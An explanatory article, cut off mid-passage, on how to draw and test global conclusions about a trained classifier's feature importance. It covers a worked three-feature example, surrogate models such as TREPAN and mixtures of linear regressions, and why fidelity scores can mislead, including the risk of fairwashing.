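# Global feature importance: drawing general conclusions about a trained classifier and testing them

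## From one prediction to the whole classifier: terms and criteria

Global feature importance is a score for how much a feature matters to a trained classifier across all the cases it handles. A feature is one input variable, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into spam and not spam. Training fits the model to examples with labels, which are the recorded right answers. Methods differ in how they define "matters", which causes a lot of the confusion in the field.

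People can read a small decision tree in full, so they don't need such scores for it. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of trees usually classify better, but they have too many parts to read. Researchers therefore infer what these models depend on, often by altering inputs and recording how the output changes.

### One prediction and the whole classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using the words of each post as features. It was right on 94% of posts kept out of training, and many people would have used it based on that figure alone. The same paper introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of that input. For one post, the words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host"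 and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

This is a local explanation, an account of why the classifier made one particular prediction. It doesn't show how the classifier handles other posts, where it might depend on theological vocabulary. A global conclusion is a claim about the classifier that is meant to hold across all its cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed more facts to reach one. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so a classifier that uses the word is more accurate on these data. The word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task.

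If the classifier depends on words of this kind, it should do badly on text that lacks them. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class, and accuracy on these fell to 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second classifier after deleting many of the words that would not carry over to other text. It did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). This is consistent with the classifier depending on such words, but because many were deleted at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "Posting".

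Local explanations do not simply add up to a global conclusion because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warned, a feature can matter greatly across the data but not at all near one input, or the reverse. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, divides methods into local ones, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. An average does not show how the model behaves in every case. If a word pushes half the posts towards one class and half towards the other, its average effect can be zero even though it affects every post.

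### Scrutability

Two papers by Wenbo Guo and coworkers call the wider aim scrutability. In *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2017) defined it as the ability to identify the inputs that are critical to the model and to recognise the dimensions, meaning features, that are "relatively more vulnerable, or could lead to misclassification". In *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied the term to explanation methods. A method has scrutability in their sense if it can draw "generalizable insights" from a model, which they specified as feature importance that generalises across all cases. Both papers contrast scrutability with explainability, their word for understanding an individual decision, and both pursue scrutability by fitting a mixture of simple regression models to the classifier's outputs.

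Only the 2017 definition explicitly includes the classifier's weak spots. A method could meet the 2018 definition by producing a general ranking of pixels, yet not help a developer predict which images the classifier will get wrong. But the 2018 paper opens by criticizing earlier methods for falling short in "foreseeing when prediction errors might occur for future cases", so its notion of a useful insight also includes errors.

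Scrutability has an older sense in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or posts. Tintarev, in an inaugural lecture at Maastricht University, lists seven purposes an explanation can serve in these systems, and defines scrutability as allowing users to tell the system it is wrong. This sense is still in use. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system at Meta, running on Instagram and Facebook, that shows people the interests it has inferred about them and lets them add or suppress entries. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. That figure measures how well the list matches the person, whereas scrutability in the sense of Guo and colleagues concerns how well a statement about a model matches what the model does.

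Their two definitions, together with the way they argue for them, give four criteria for a good global conclusion.

A general conclusion about a classifier has to cover all cases, so anyone drawing one must state what the cases are. The classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, behaves very differently on "all newsgroup posts of this kind" than on "all English text".

It also has to be faithful to the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a substitute model agrees with the classifier's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Guo and colleagues in 2018 called it an important prerequisite for any general insight. If a substitute disagrees with the classifier, a feature ranking taken from it describes the substitute rather than the classifier.

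Another criterion is that a conclusion should let someone name in advance a kind of input on which the classifier will fail. In the 2017 paper, the important pixels for every handwritten digit lay near the centre of the image, so Guo and colleagues inferred that the classifier might recognise only centred digits. They then checked this inference with altered images. The conclusion about header words also meets the criterion, since it implies that the classifier will do poorly on web pages.

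Finally, tests must show that the features named in the conclusion matter more than other features. The 2018 paper's criterion was that altering the named pixels should change the classifications far more than altering the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Without this comparison, a test shows little, because almost any classifier fails if enough of its input changes.

### A classifier with three features

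None of these criteria defines "important." An example small enough to work out by hand makes the possible meanings easy to tell apart.

Each case has three yes/no features, x1, x2 and x3, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the data x1 and x3 are independent fair coins, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. One can picture x1 and x2 as a single thermometer reading stored twice, as "above 38 °C" and "above 100.4 °F". The classifier outputs 1 only when x1 and x3 are both 1:

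f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 · x3

It never reads x2. It is also always right, so the label is 1 in exactly the cases where the output is 1.

Three yes/no features allow eight inputs, but only four occur: 000, 001, 110 and 111 (feature values in order), each a quarter of the time. In the other four, x1 and x2 disagree. These are off-distribution inputs, which means they are unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on, and its output on them may be arbitrary. The formula still gives an output for them, but the data contain no labels to check it against.

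In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an earlier, two-feature version of this example. Their model returns x1, and x2 always equals x1. They called x2 obviously irrelevant, then showed that one established feature-scoring method gives it a nonzero score. Whether that is a mistake depends on which claim the score was supposed to support.

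### Four claims in one word

"This feature is important" can mean at least four things. The distinctions below largely follow *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), which classifies notions of importance by the conditions under which a feature has no importance.

*The output depends on the feature.* For at least one possible input, changing this feature alone changes the output. For Raskutti and colleagues, a feature lacks importance in this sense if one can write the output as a function of the other features alone, over the whole input space. In the example, x1 and x3 are important in this sense and x2 is not. This criterion does not depend on the labels, the frequencies of the cases, or the causal order of things outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues explain the last point by separating the true properties of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm, since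 only those numbers cause the output. However, testing the effect of x1 while holding x2 fixed requires changing 111 to 011, an input that never occurs.

*Accuracy depends on the feature.* This claim brings in the labels. A classifier's output can depend on a feature that is pure noise, without any gain in accuracy. The claim also has two versions that are easy to confuse. One concerns the trained classifier as it stands, whose accuracy depends on x1 and x3 but not on x2. The other compares the best classifiers one could train with and without the feature, which is how Raskutti and colleagues define importance for prediction. Under the second version, x1 has no importance, because a new classifier could use x2 instead and still always be right. Without x3, the best possible accuracy drops to 75%, because the label is always 0 when x1 is 0 but equally likely to be 0 or 1 when x1 is 1. A score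 of this kind therefore always depends on how the feature is removed. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing such scores, makes the same point and adds that the scores are not equivalent to general measures of statistical dependence.

*The feature helps settle the output.* A sufficient set is a set of features whose values settle the classifier's output whatever the other features are. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define it both for a single input and for the whole classifier, where the same set has to work for every input. For the whole example classifier, the smallest sufficient set is x1 together with x3. For single inputs it varies. In case 001, x1 = 0 is enough, and x3 contributes nothing. In case 000, flipping either x1 or x3 alone leaves the output at 0, so near this input the output seems to depend on neither. Yet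 either value is enough to settle the output at 0, so a search for sufficient sets finds two where flipping one feature at a time finds nothing.

Over all possible inputs, "the output depends on it" and "it helps settle the output" are equivalent as yes-or-no claims about a feature. If changing a feature changes the output at some input, every sufficient set for that input must contain the feature. The two claims differ in particular cases, in any count of how often a feature matters, and when we consider only inputs that occur. Among those inputs, x2 and x3 settle the output just as well as x1 and x3 do, though the classifier never uses x2.

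*The label in the world is related to the feature.* This claim is about whatever produced the data and need not involve the classifier. In the example, x2 is informative because the label is 1 half the time when x2 is 1 and never when x2 is 0. But once either x1 or x2 is known, the other adds nothing. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know whether one biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether it is still needed once all the others have been measured, or whether some chosen group of others could replace it. According to the paper, no single importance score can give insight into more than one of these associations. A feature can even be needed alongside the others without being associated with the label on its own. For example, if the label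 is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ, neither coin alone is associated with the label, but the two together determine it.

Whether a feature causes the outcome is a separate question from whether it helps predict it. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X changes M and M changes Y. Intervening on X changes Y, but X does not help predict Y once M is known.

| Claim | x1 | x2 | x3 |
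|---|---|---|---|
| The output depends on it | yes | no | yes |
| Accuracy depends on it, for the trained classifier | yes | no | yes |
| Accuracy depends on it, for the best retrained classifier | no | no | yes |
| It helps settle the output, over all eight inputs | yes | no | yes |
| It helps settle the output, over the four that occur | yes | yes | yes |
| The label is related to it, taken alone | yes | yes | yes |
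| The label is related to it, given the other two | no | no | yes |

All the disagreement is over x1 and its copy. Real data seldom contain exact copies, but neighbouring pixels, near-synonyms and overlapping medical measurements come close, and they cause the same disagreements to varying degrees.

The copy also shows that the data alone cannot reveal which features a classifier uses. Models that compute x2 · x3 or x1 · x2 · x3 are also right in every case that occurs, though they use different features from the example classifier. A substitute of the form x2 · x3 would agree with the example classifier on every case in the data, which is perfect fidelity on that set, but it would include x3, which the classifier ignores. The difference matters when the data change. If the field that stores x1 breaks and always holds 0, the example classifier outputs 0 for everyone and misses every positive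 case, while a classifier computing x2 · x3 is unaffected. Predicting that failure requires knowing which features the output depends on. Studying the label cannot provide that knowledge, because the label is related to the features in the same way whichever of the three models was trained.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split in health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed SHAP values. A feature's SHAP value is its share of one prediction, averaged over all orders in which features could be revealed. One version of the calculation gives body mass index no importance because the model does not contain it, while another gives it some because it is correlated with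 features in the model.

Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model depends on. In a test on real loan data, Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to the average one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that gives unused features no importance. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares little about any one model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the other version recovered more of the causal genes. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explanation, since the aim is usually to explain the model itself. Even then, an unused feature's score can be useful, because a lender may delete a protected attribute from its data and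 still have a model that tracks the attribute through correlated features.

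## Approximating the whole classifier with simpler models

Being true to the model requires some way of finding out what the model computes. A common approach is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model trained on the classifier's outputs and read in its place. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and run the classifier on each one.
2. Fit a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a linear regression, using the classifier's outputs where one would normally use the true labels.
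3. Measure fidelity, preferably on inputs that played no part in the fit.
4. Read the surrogate and attribute what it shows to the classifier.

The final step is an inference that can be wrong even when fidelity is high. For example, x2 · x3 matched x1 · x3 on every case in the data, even though the two products use different features. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which inputs one uses to fit and test the surrogate.

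### Extracting a decision tree

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* applied this recipe to neural networks. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, which puts each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. Ordinary tree-learning programs choose each test using the labelled examples that reach that point in the tree. Few examples reach the deeper points, so the tests chosen there are often poor. TREPAN can generate more examples, because the network can label any input. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test, generating new ones when there wasn't enough training data. It draws each feature of a new case at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, while ensuring that the case satisfies the tests on the path to its place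 in the tree.

The tree grows first where it stands to gain the most agreement with the network. TREPAN scores each unfinished node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that receives 20% of cases and agrees on 70% of them scores 0.06, so it is split before a node with 5% of cases and 40% agreement, which scores 0.03. A single test can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three hold", so a small tree can express what would otherwise take many branches. The tree stops growing at a node once it is almost certain that the network puts nearly all cases there in one class. Craven and Shavlik also capped the whole tree at 15 tests.

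They compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, built from the true labels. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
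| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The trees copied from the networks were more accurate than the trees learned from the labels, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. They were also small: on the protein-coding task, the trees TREPAN copied from the networks used 10 tests on average, while those C4.5 learned from the labels used 155.

These fidelity figures should be compared with how often the network agrees with a tree trained without access to it, rather than with zero. On the promoter task, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the C4.5 tree, trained without the network, on 15.6%. With two classes, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so these two must have agreed on at least 75% of cases. TREPAN's fidelity of 85.7% is therefore at most 10.7 percentage points higher than C4.5's.

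High overall fidelity can also hide the cases where a surrogate fails. If a classifier is right on 94% of cases and its surrogate is right on all of them, the surrogate's fidelity is 94%, but it disagrees with the classifier on every error and is useless for understanding those errors. *NN2Rules* (2022), which introduces a method for turning neural networks into lists of rules, therefore also measures fidelity on only the test cases that the network gets wrong. It uses a simple version of TREPAN as one of its baselines.

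TREPAN generates cases by a form of marginal replacement, which fills in a feature with values drawn without regard to the other features. In the three-feature example, this produces inputs on which x1 and x2 disagree. The classifier's outputs there follow x1, so a tree fitted to them will test x1 and leave x2 out, whereas a tree fitted only to the four inputs that occur could test either one. But half of the generated inputs are off-distribution, so part of the tree's limited size is used to match the classifier on inputs where nobody will use it.

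Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tried to generate more realistic cases by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training inputs. They drew new inputs from this mixture, keeping to those that would reach the part of the tree being built. Features still vary independently within each cluster, so the mixture captures only dependence that comes from differences between clusters. In six comparisons on medical classification data, their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, another standard program. Some of the gains were small. For a random forest (a large ensemble of trees) that classified breast cancer cases, their tree had an F1 score, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, of 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART. The gain was larger for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, where the scores were 0.900 and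 0.818.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether repeated extractions give the same tree, which matters if someone is going to draw conclusions from it. They extracted ten trees from one random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and counted how often corresponding nodes used the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 sampled inputs per decision, 52% of nodes matched on average, and with 20,000 the figure was 67%. For an older extraction method, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even with the better method and the larger sample, a third of the nodes varied with the random sample. Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, their tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data, but that tree may still differ from the classifier.

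Some classifiers can be reproduced exactly instead of approximated. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is agreement on a finite set of points, from exact equivalence, which is agreement on every possible input. It cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to compile any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into a single tree of minimal size that computes the same function. This tree must depend on the same features as the ensemble, so a copy like x2 cannot replace x1. However, even the smallest equivalent tree can be much too large to read.

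### A mixture of linear regressions

A linear regression is even easier to read than a tree, because each feature has one coefficient. One regression usually can't approximate a neural network over all its inputs, but several might, if each covers part of the data. Guo and colleagues used this idea to try to make neural networks scrutable.

They fit each class separately. For the class "digit 3", for example, the data are the samples x_i of that class together with the probabilities p_i that the classifier gives to "3". A linear regression can produce any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so they first apply the logit transformation:

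y_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6.

When a simpler model is fit only to images of threes, its coefficients can show which pixels make the classifier more or less confident that an image is a three. They provide less evidence about what separates a three from an eight, because the fit includes no images of eights.

The surrogate itself is a mixture of J linear regressions:

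y_i | x_i ~ Σ_j π_j N(x_i β_j, σ_j²), for j = 1 to J

Each regression j has a vector β_j with one coefficient per feature, and a noise level σ_j. N is the normal distribution, here centred on the prediction x_i β_j. The mixing weight π_j is the share of cases that belong to regression j. The unobserved label z_i identifies the regression that case i came from.

If every case had its own regression, the fit would be perfect and nobody would learn anything general from it. Guo and colleagues want many cases to share a few regressions, so they put a "stick-breaking" prior on the weights. A prior is a probability distribution that states, before any data come in, which values are plausible. Imagine a stick of length 1. Break off a fraction u_1 and call it π_1, then break a fraction u_2 off the rest and call it π_2, and so on:

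π_1 = u_1
π_j = u_j (1 − u_1)(1 − u_2) … (1 − u_{j−1})

Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few regressions cover most of the cases. A larger α spreads the cases over more regressions. The method estimates α along with the other parameters, so the number of regressions with substantial weight depends partly on the data. J is only an upper limit on that number, and the last regression receives the rest of the stick.

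Images cause another difficulty. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, has 784 pixels, most of them black, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Ordinary regression gives unstable coefficients on such data. The usual remedy is a penalty on large coefficients, and the elastic net combines two kinds. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, which spreads weight across features that move together. As a prior on the coefficients of regression j, an elastic net has the form

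f_k(β_j) ∝ exp(−[λ_{1,k} Σ_l |β_{jl}| + λ_{2,k} Σ_l β_{jl}²] / (2σ_j²))

where l runs over the features, λ_{1,k} sets the strength of the lasso part and λ_{2,k} the strength of the ridge part.

Guo and colleagues use K of these nets with different strengths, and combine them into one prior:

P(β_j) = Σ_k w_k f_k(β_j), for k = 1 to K

A second set of hidden labels, c_j, assigns each regression to one of the elastic nets. The regression for one group of samples can then be close to a pure lasso and use few features, while the regression for another is close to ridge and uses broad patches of pixels. The method is therefore called a Dirichlet process mixture model with multiple elastic nets (DMM-MEN).

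Handling correlated features this way can assign importance to features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier uses x1 but not its exact copy x2, and the surrogate regression needs a total coefficient b on the two. The lasso part of the penalty is the same however b is divided, provided neither share is negative, but the ridge part is smallest when each feature gets b/2. The surrogate therefore gives x2 half of the importance. Guo and colleagues present this grouping of correlated features as an advantage, and it does stabilise the fit. However, it gives a wrong answer about which features the output depends on, and no fidelity test on ordinary data can detect the error.

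All these unknowns depend on each other, and no formula gives their values directly. Guo and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long series of random draws from the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. The sampler draws a new label for each case given the current regressions, choosing regressions that fit the case well with higher probability. It then draws new coefficients, noise levels, weights and penalty strengths given the labels, and repeats. It draws directly from the required distribution where it can (Gibbs sampling) and otherwise proposes a value and accepts or rejects it with a suitable probability (Metropolis–Hastings). The numbering of the regressions is arbitrary, so regression 1 in one draw may be regression 3 in another, and a relabelling step matches them before the draws are averaged.

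This produces a short list of regressions instead of a separate explanation for every case. Guo and colleagues displayed the 150 most important pixels for each class as a heat map.

### How close the mixture came

In the 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues compared the mixture's approximation error with LIME's on three classifiers. One was a neural network that recognized handwritten digits. The other two, a random forest and a support vector machine, classified 1,945 newsgroup posts as being about IBM PC or Mac hardware. They used the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of the gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's.

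| Classifier | Class | Mixture | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Digit 0 | 0.0040 | 0.4284 |
| Neural network | Digit 1 | 0.0264 | 0.3151 |
| Neural network | Digit 5 | 0.0022 | 0.1530 |
| Random forest | IBM PC posts | 0.2449 | 0.4803 |
| Random forest | Mac posts | 0.1839 | 0.3249 |
| Support vector machine | IBM PC posts | 0.1597 | 0.2344 |
| Support vector machine | Mac posts | 0.1172 | 0.1221 |

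The mixture did far better than LIME on all ten digits, since even its worst result, on digit 1, was far better than LIME's best, on digit 5. The gap was much smaller on text, and there is almost no gap in the last row.

The digit results are less impressive than they look. Guo and colleagues computed the errors on training samples, the same cases they had used to fit the surrogate. A mixture with 784 coefficients in each regression can match outputs it has already been fitted to without being able to predict new ones. (The printed formula for the RMSE also lacks the square, presumably a misprint, since without it positive and negative errors would cancel.)

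The table also has no simple baseline. A good digit classifier gives nearly all images of zeros a probability close to 1 for "zero". If the errors are on the probability scale, a surrogate that always answers 1 would also have a very small error, while telling us nothing about any pixel. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that deals with this problem:

skill = 1 − (squared disagreement of the surrogate) / (squared disagreement of a reference)

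The reference can be a constant. A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier, 0 means it is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. Without this score, one can't tell how much of 0.0040 is due to the mixture and how much to how little the outputs vary.

Both text classifiers have their own feature weights, which allowed a different kind of check. Guo and colleagues compared the surrogate's four top-ranked words for each class with the classifier's four most heavily weighted words. The sets matched in every case, with slight differences in order for the support vector machine. For Mac posts, the random forest's words were "mac", "apple", "quadra" and "edu". The last comes from e-mail addresses and is probably a shortcut. This is better evidence than the error table because it compares features directly, not just outputs. However, it covers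 only four words per class, on a task where a few words like "mac" reveal the class. It also doesn't show that the surrogate would find the right pixels in a neural network, which has no such list to check against. To test that, Guo and colleagues changed the pixels and observed the effect on the classifications.

Guo and colleagues reported in 2018 that fitting the mixture took 105 minutes on MNIST and 115 minutes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, which they considered normal for training a complex model. Larger inputs, such as ImageNet photographs, are a more serious obstacle because there are not enough data to estimate all the coefficients, fitting would require a great deal of computation, and reducing the number of dimensions first distorts the data. They therefore explained only single predictions of the ImageNet classifier, using altered copies of each image, and drew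 no global conclusions. They also warned that the method may do poorly on models of time series because it treats features independently and ignores their order in time.

### Choosing a regression for a new case

The mixing weights π_j in the formula don't depend on x, so regression 1 gets the same weight for every image. A new case's features therefore don't indicate which regression applies to it.

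One can work out the right regression if the classifier's output is available. By Bayes' rule, the probability that case i belongs to regression j is

P(z_i = j | x_i, y_i) ∝ π_j N(y_i | x_i β_j, σ_j²)

which is high when regression j comes close to the actual output y_i. But y_i is what the surrogate was supposed to supply. Without it, the best one can do is average the regressions by their overall weights:

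E[y | x] = Σ_j π_j x β_j = x (Σ_j π_j β_j)

The right-hand side is a single linear regression with averaged coefficients, so the mixture is no more flexible than one linear regression for predicting the classifier's output on average.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the classifier's logit is |x|, the distance from zero. If we fit two regressions, y = x and y = −x, each with weight 1/2, one of them is always exactly right. Someone who picks the regression after seeing the output will therefore report an error of 0, but someone who has only x gets the average prediction, which is 0 everywhere. Its RMSE is about 0.58, twice the 0.29 from always answering 0.5. On Burger's scale, with the constant 0.5 as the reference, the skill is −3. The averaged coefficient is also 0, which would suggest that x doesn't matter,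 even though the output depends only on x.

Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Model-based clustering via linear cluster-weighted models* (2012) calls the underlying assumption "assignment independence", a term from Hennig (2000), and judges ordinary mixtures of regressions inadequate for most applications because of it. *Mixture regression for observational data, with application to functional regression models* (Hoshikawa, 2013) also objects that, in these models, the inputs carry no information about which group a case belongs to. The harm depends on the data. In simulations in *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026), weights that ignored the inputs led to poor predictions when the groups differed in their inputs, but did no harm when they hardly differed.

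The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. Hoshikawa models the inputs and the outputs together, so that each group has its own typical inputs. If p_j(x) is how common input x is in group j, the weights become

π_j(x) = π_j p_j(x) / Σ_l π_l p_l(x)

In the small example, the surrogate would assign all positive values of x to y = x and all negative values to y = −x, so it would reproduce |x| exactly. *Bayesian dependent mixture models* (2023) describes the result as a locally weighted mixture of linear regressions, and says that letting the weights depend on the input is key to capturing nonlinear relationships.

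Guo and colleagues don't discuss the problem, which affects some of their claims more than others. When they explain a prediction the classifier has already made, they can legitimately use its output to choose a regression. The 2017 error table is more doubtful. They describe finding, for any sample, the regression that best approximates the classifier's output, and if they computed the errors that way, the table shows how well the best-fitting regression does when it is chosen using that output. The problem most weakens their claim to foresee errors, because knowing that pixel 300 matters a lot in regression 2 doesn't help predict failures unless someone can tell which future images regression 2 covers.

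Guo and colleagues also assumed that a single regression is enough to describe the classifier's behaviour around each case. One reviewer of their paper called this assumption "quite strong", but still recommended the approach as good and systematic. Guo and colleagues replied in the paper that one could assign a case to a combination of regressions and add up the coefficients. That would relax the assumption, but it wouldn't by itself make the choice of regressions depend on the input.

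### What fidelity leaves out

Suppose now that someone has measured fidelity properly, on new inputs and without looking at the answers, and that it is high. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asked whether such a surrogate also captures what makes the original model accurate. He measured fidelity with a linearity score, where f is a neural network and g is the linear model that best matches its outputs:

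λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

This is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a linear model can reproduce. It equals Burger's skill score with the network's average output as the reference.

On data about medical insurance costs the score was 0.92, so the surrogate closely matched the network. Eshbaugh then compared all the models with the true costs. The network explained 0.87 of the variance in those costs, and a plain linear model trained directly on them explained 0.78. The surrogate, a linear model trained to copy the network, explained only 0.67.

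The surrogate scores lower than the network because it drops everything nonlinear. More surprisingly, it also scores lower than the plain linear model. If both linear models are least-squares fits and the scores refer to the same cases, the two can differ only through the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The difference of 0.11 would then be most of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. In that case, the surrogate copied a systematic mistake from the network, as an accurate explanation of the model should. Its coefficients become misleading when someone reads them as facts about insurance costs.

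Eshbaugh's other main test used house prices in California. He trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested on the top and bottom 10% as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle and about the same at the top, but only 0.289 at the bottom, so the score from the middle was a poor guide to how well the surrogate would match the network in poor districts. In the middle, the surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network. At the top it predicted them more accurately than the network, even though its fidelity was about the same, because the network's own predictions had become worse.

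These are regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number, and classifiers can behave differently. TREPAN's trees copy a network and are more accurate than trees learned from the labels, so copying a network does not always reduce accuracy. Even so, recent work on classifiers supports the distinction between matching a model and learning about its subject.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, write surrogates for 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. The language model could only send inputs and receive the predicted log-odds (the logit). Its surrogates reproduced the log-odds of later patients with an average R² of 0.976, on the same kind of scale as Eshbaugh's score, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst had specified. But its formulas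 were much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not read such a description at a glance.

Fidelity was lowest for the neural networks, at 0.941, and highest for the logistic regressions, at 0.995. But the unmodified neural networks were no better than the logistic regressions at ranking patients by risk, so much of the complexity that the surrogates missed appears to have had no predictive value. In the insurance data, the surrogate missed the part that made the network better than a linear model. A fidelity score can't distinguish these situations because it is calculated without the true outcomes.

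From the eight unmodified models, the language model also listed 601 relationships that went against expectation or standard medical knowledge. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. The surrogates were accurately describing models that contained a good deal of noise.

Overall fidelity is an average, so it mostly reflects the most common kind of input in the test. *AtomEx*, by Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), builds scorecards for an image classifier. A scorecard gives points when recognisable regions, such as wheels or rows of windows, cover enough of the picture, and it accepts the picture as a school bus if the total is high enough. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time, counting accepted and rejected images equally. But most of the rejected images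 were easy, because almost any random photograph looks different from a school bus. Against the five classes that the classifier treats as most similar, fidelity was 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses, where guessing would give 50%. These similar classes matter most to a developer looking for likely confusions.

Burger found a similar pattern with surrogates for single predictions of a binary classifier. He chose 50 points near the classifier's decision boundary and fitted a surrogate around each. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and classifier was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close to the point, so the larger errors there barely affected the overall average.

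A surrogate can also match the classifier better for some social groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that when sparse decision trees and additive models were tested as global surrogates, their fidelity for a subgroup of people differed from the average by up to 13.5%. Gaps remained when the classifier's training data contained equal numbers from each subgroup.

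Even if two surrogates matched the classifier equally well everywhere, they could still rank the features differently. In another experiment, using census records and a random forest, Burger shuffled the columns of the data used to fit the surrogates, which breaks the connections between features. The most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations, compared with 8% when he only drew a fresh sample. Disagreement with the forest on real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so fidelity gave no reason to prefer one set of coefficients to another. This happened even though each surrogate covered only a small region, where a linear model has the least to explain.

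Someone who wants a classifier to look fair can exploit this freedom. For example, a classifier might approve 30% of men and 10% of women, in groups of equal size. A surrogate that approves the same people plus another 10% of the women would disagree with it on only 5% of all cases but halve the gap between the groups. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) searched for such surrogates among logistic regressions. On census data about income, it found surrogates with fidelity above 92% and less than half the classifier's unfairness, for all four fairness measures and every type of classifier tested. On data about bank marketing, the fidelity was above 96%. An auditor who saw only the surrogate and its fidelity score would conclude that the classifier was much fairer than it is.

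## Combining explanations of single predictions

A surrogate for the whole classifier has to be both simple and accurate everywhere, and often no such model exists. A local explanation only has to be accurate near one case, so researchers have tried to draw global conclusions from many local explanations. They show people a few representative explanations, keep a small set of local models that together cover most cases, or average each feature's scores over the whole dataset.

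### Picking a few explanations to show

When LIME explains the classification of a text, its altered copies are the same text with random words deleted. It chooses the coefficients of its linear model g to minimise

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original text. The linear model is limited to a few words so that a person can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features an explanation should contain. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them.

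Nobody will read thousands of such explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick to choose a small number to show. It starts from a table W, in which W_ij is the size of word j's coefficient in the explanation of text i, ignoring the sign. The importance of a word is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and the coverage of a chosen set V of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them:

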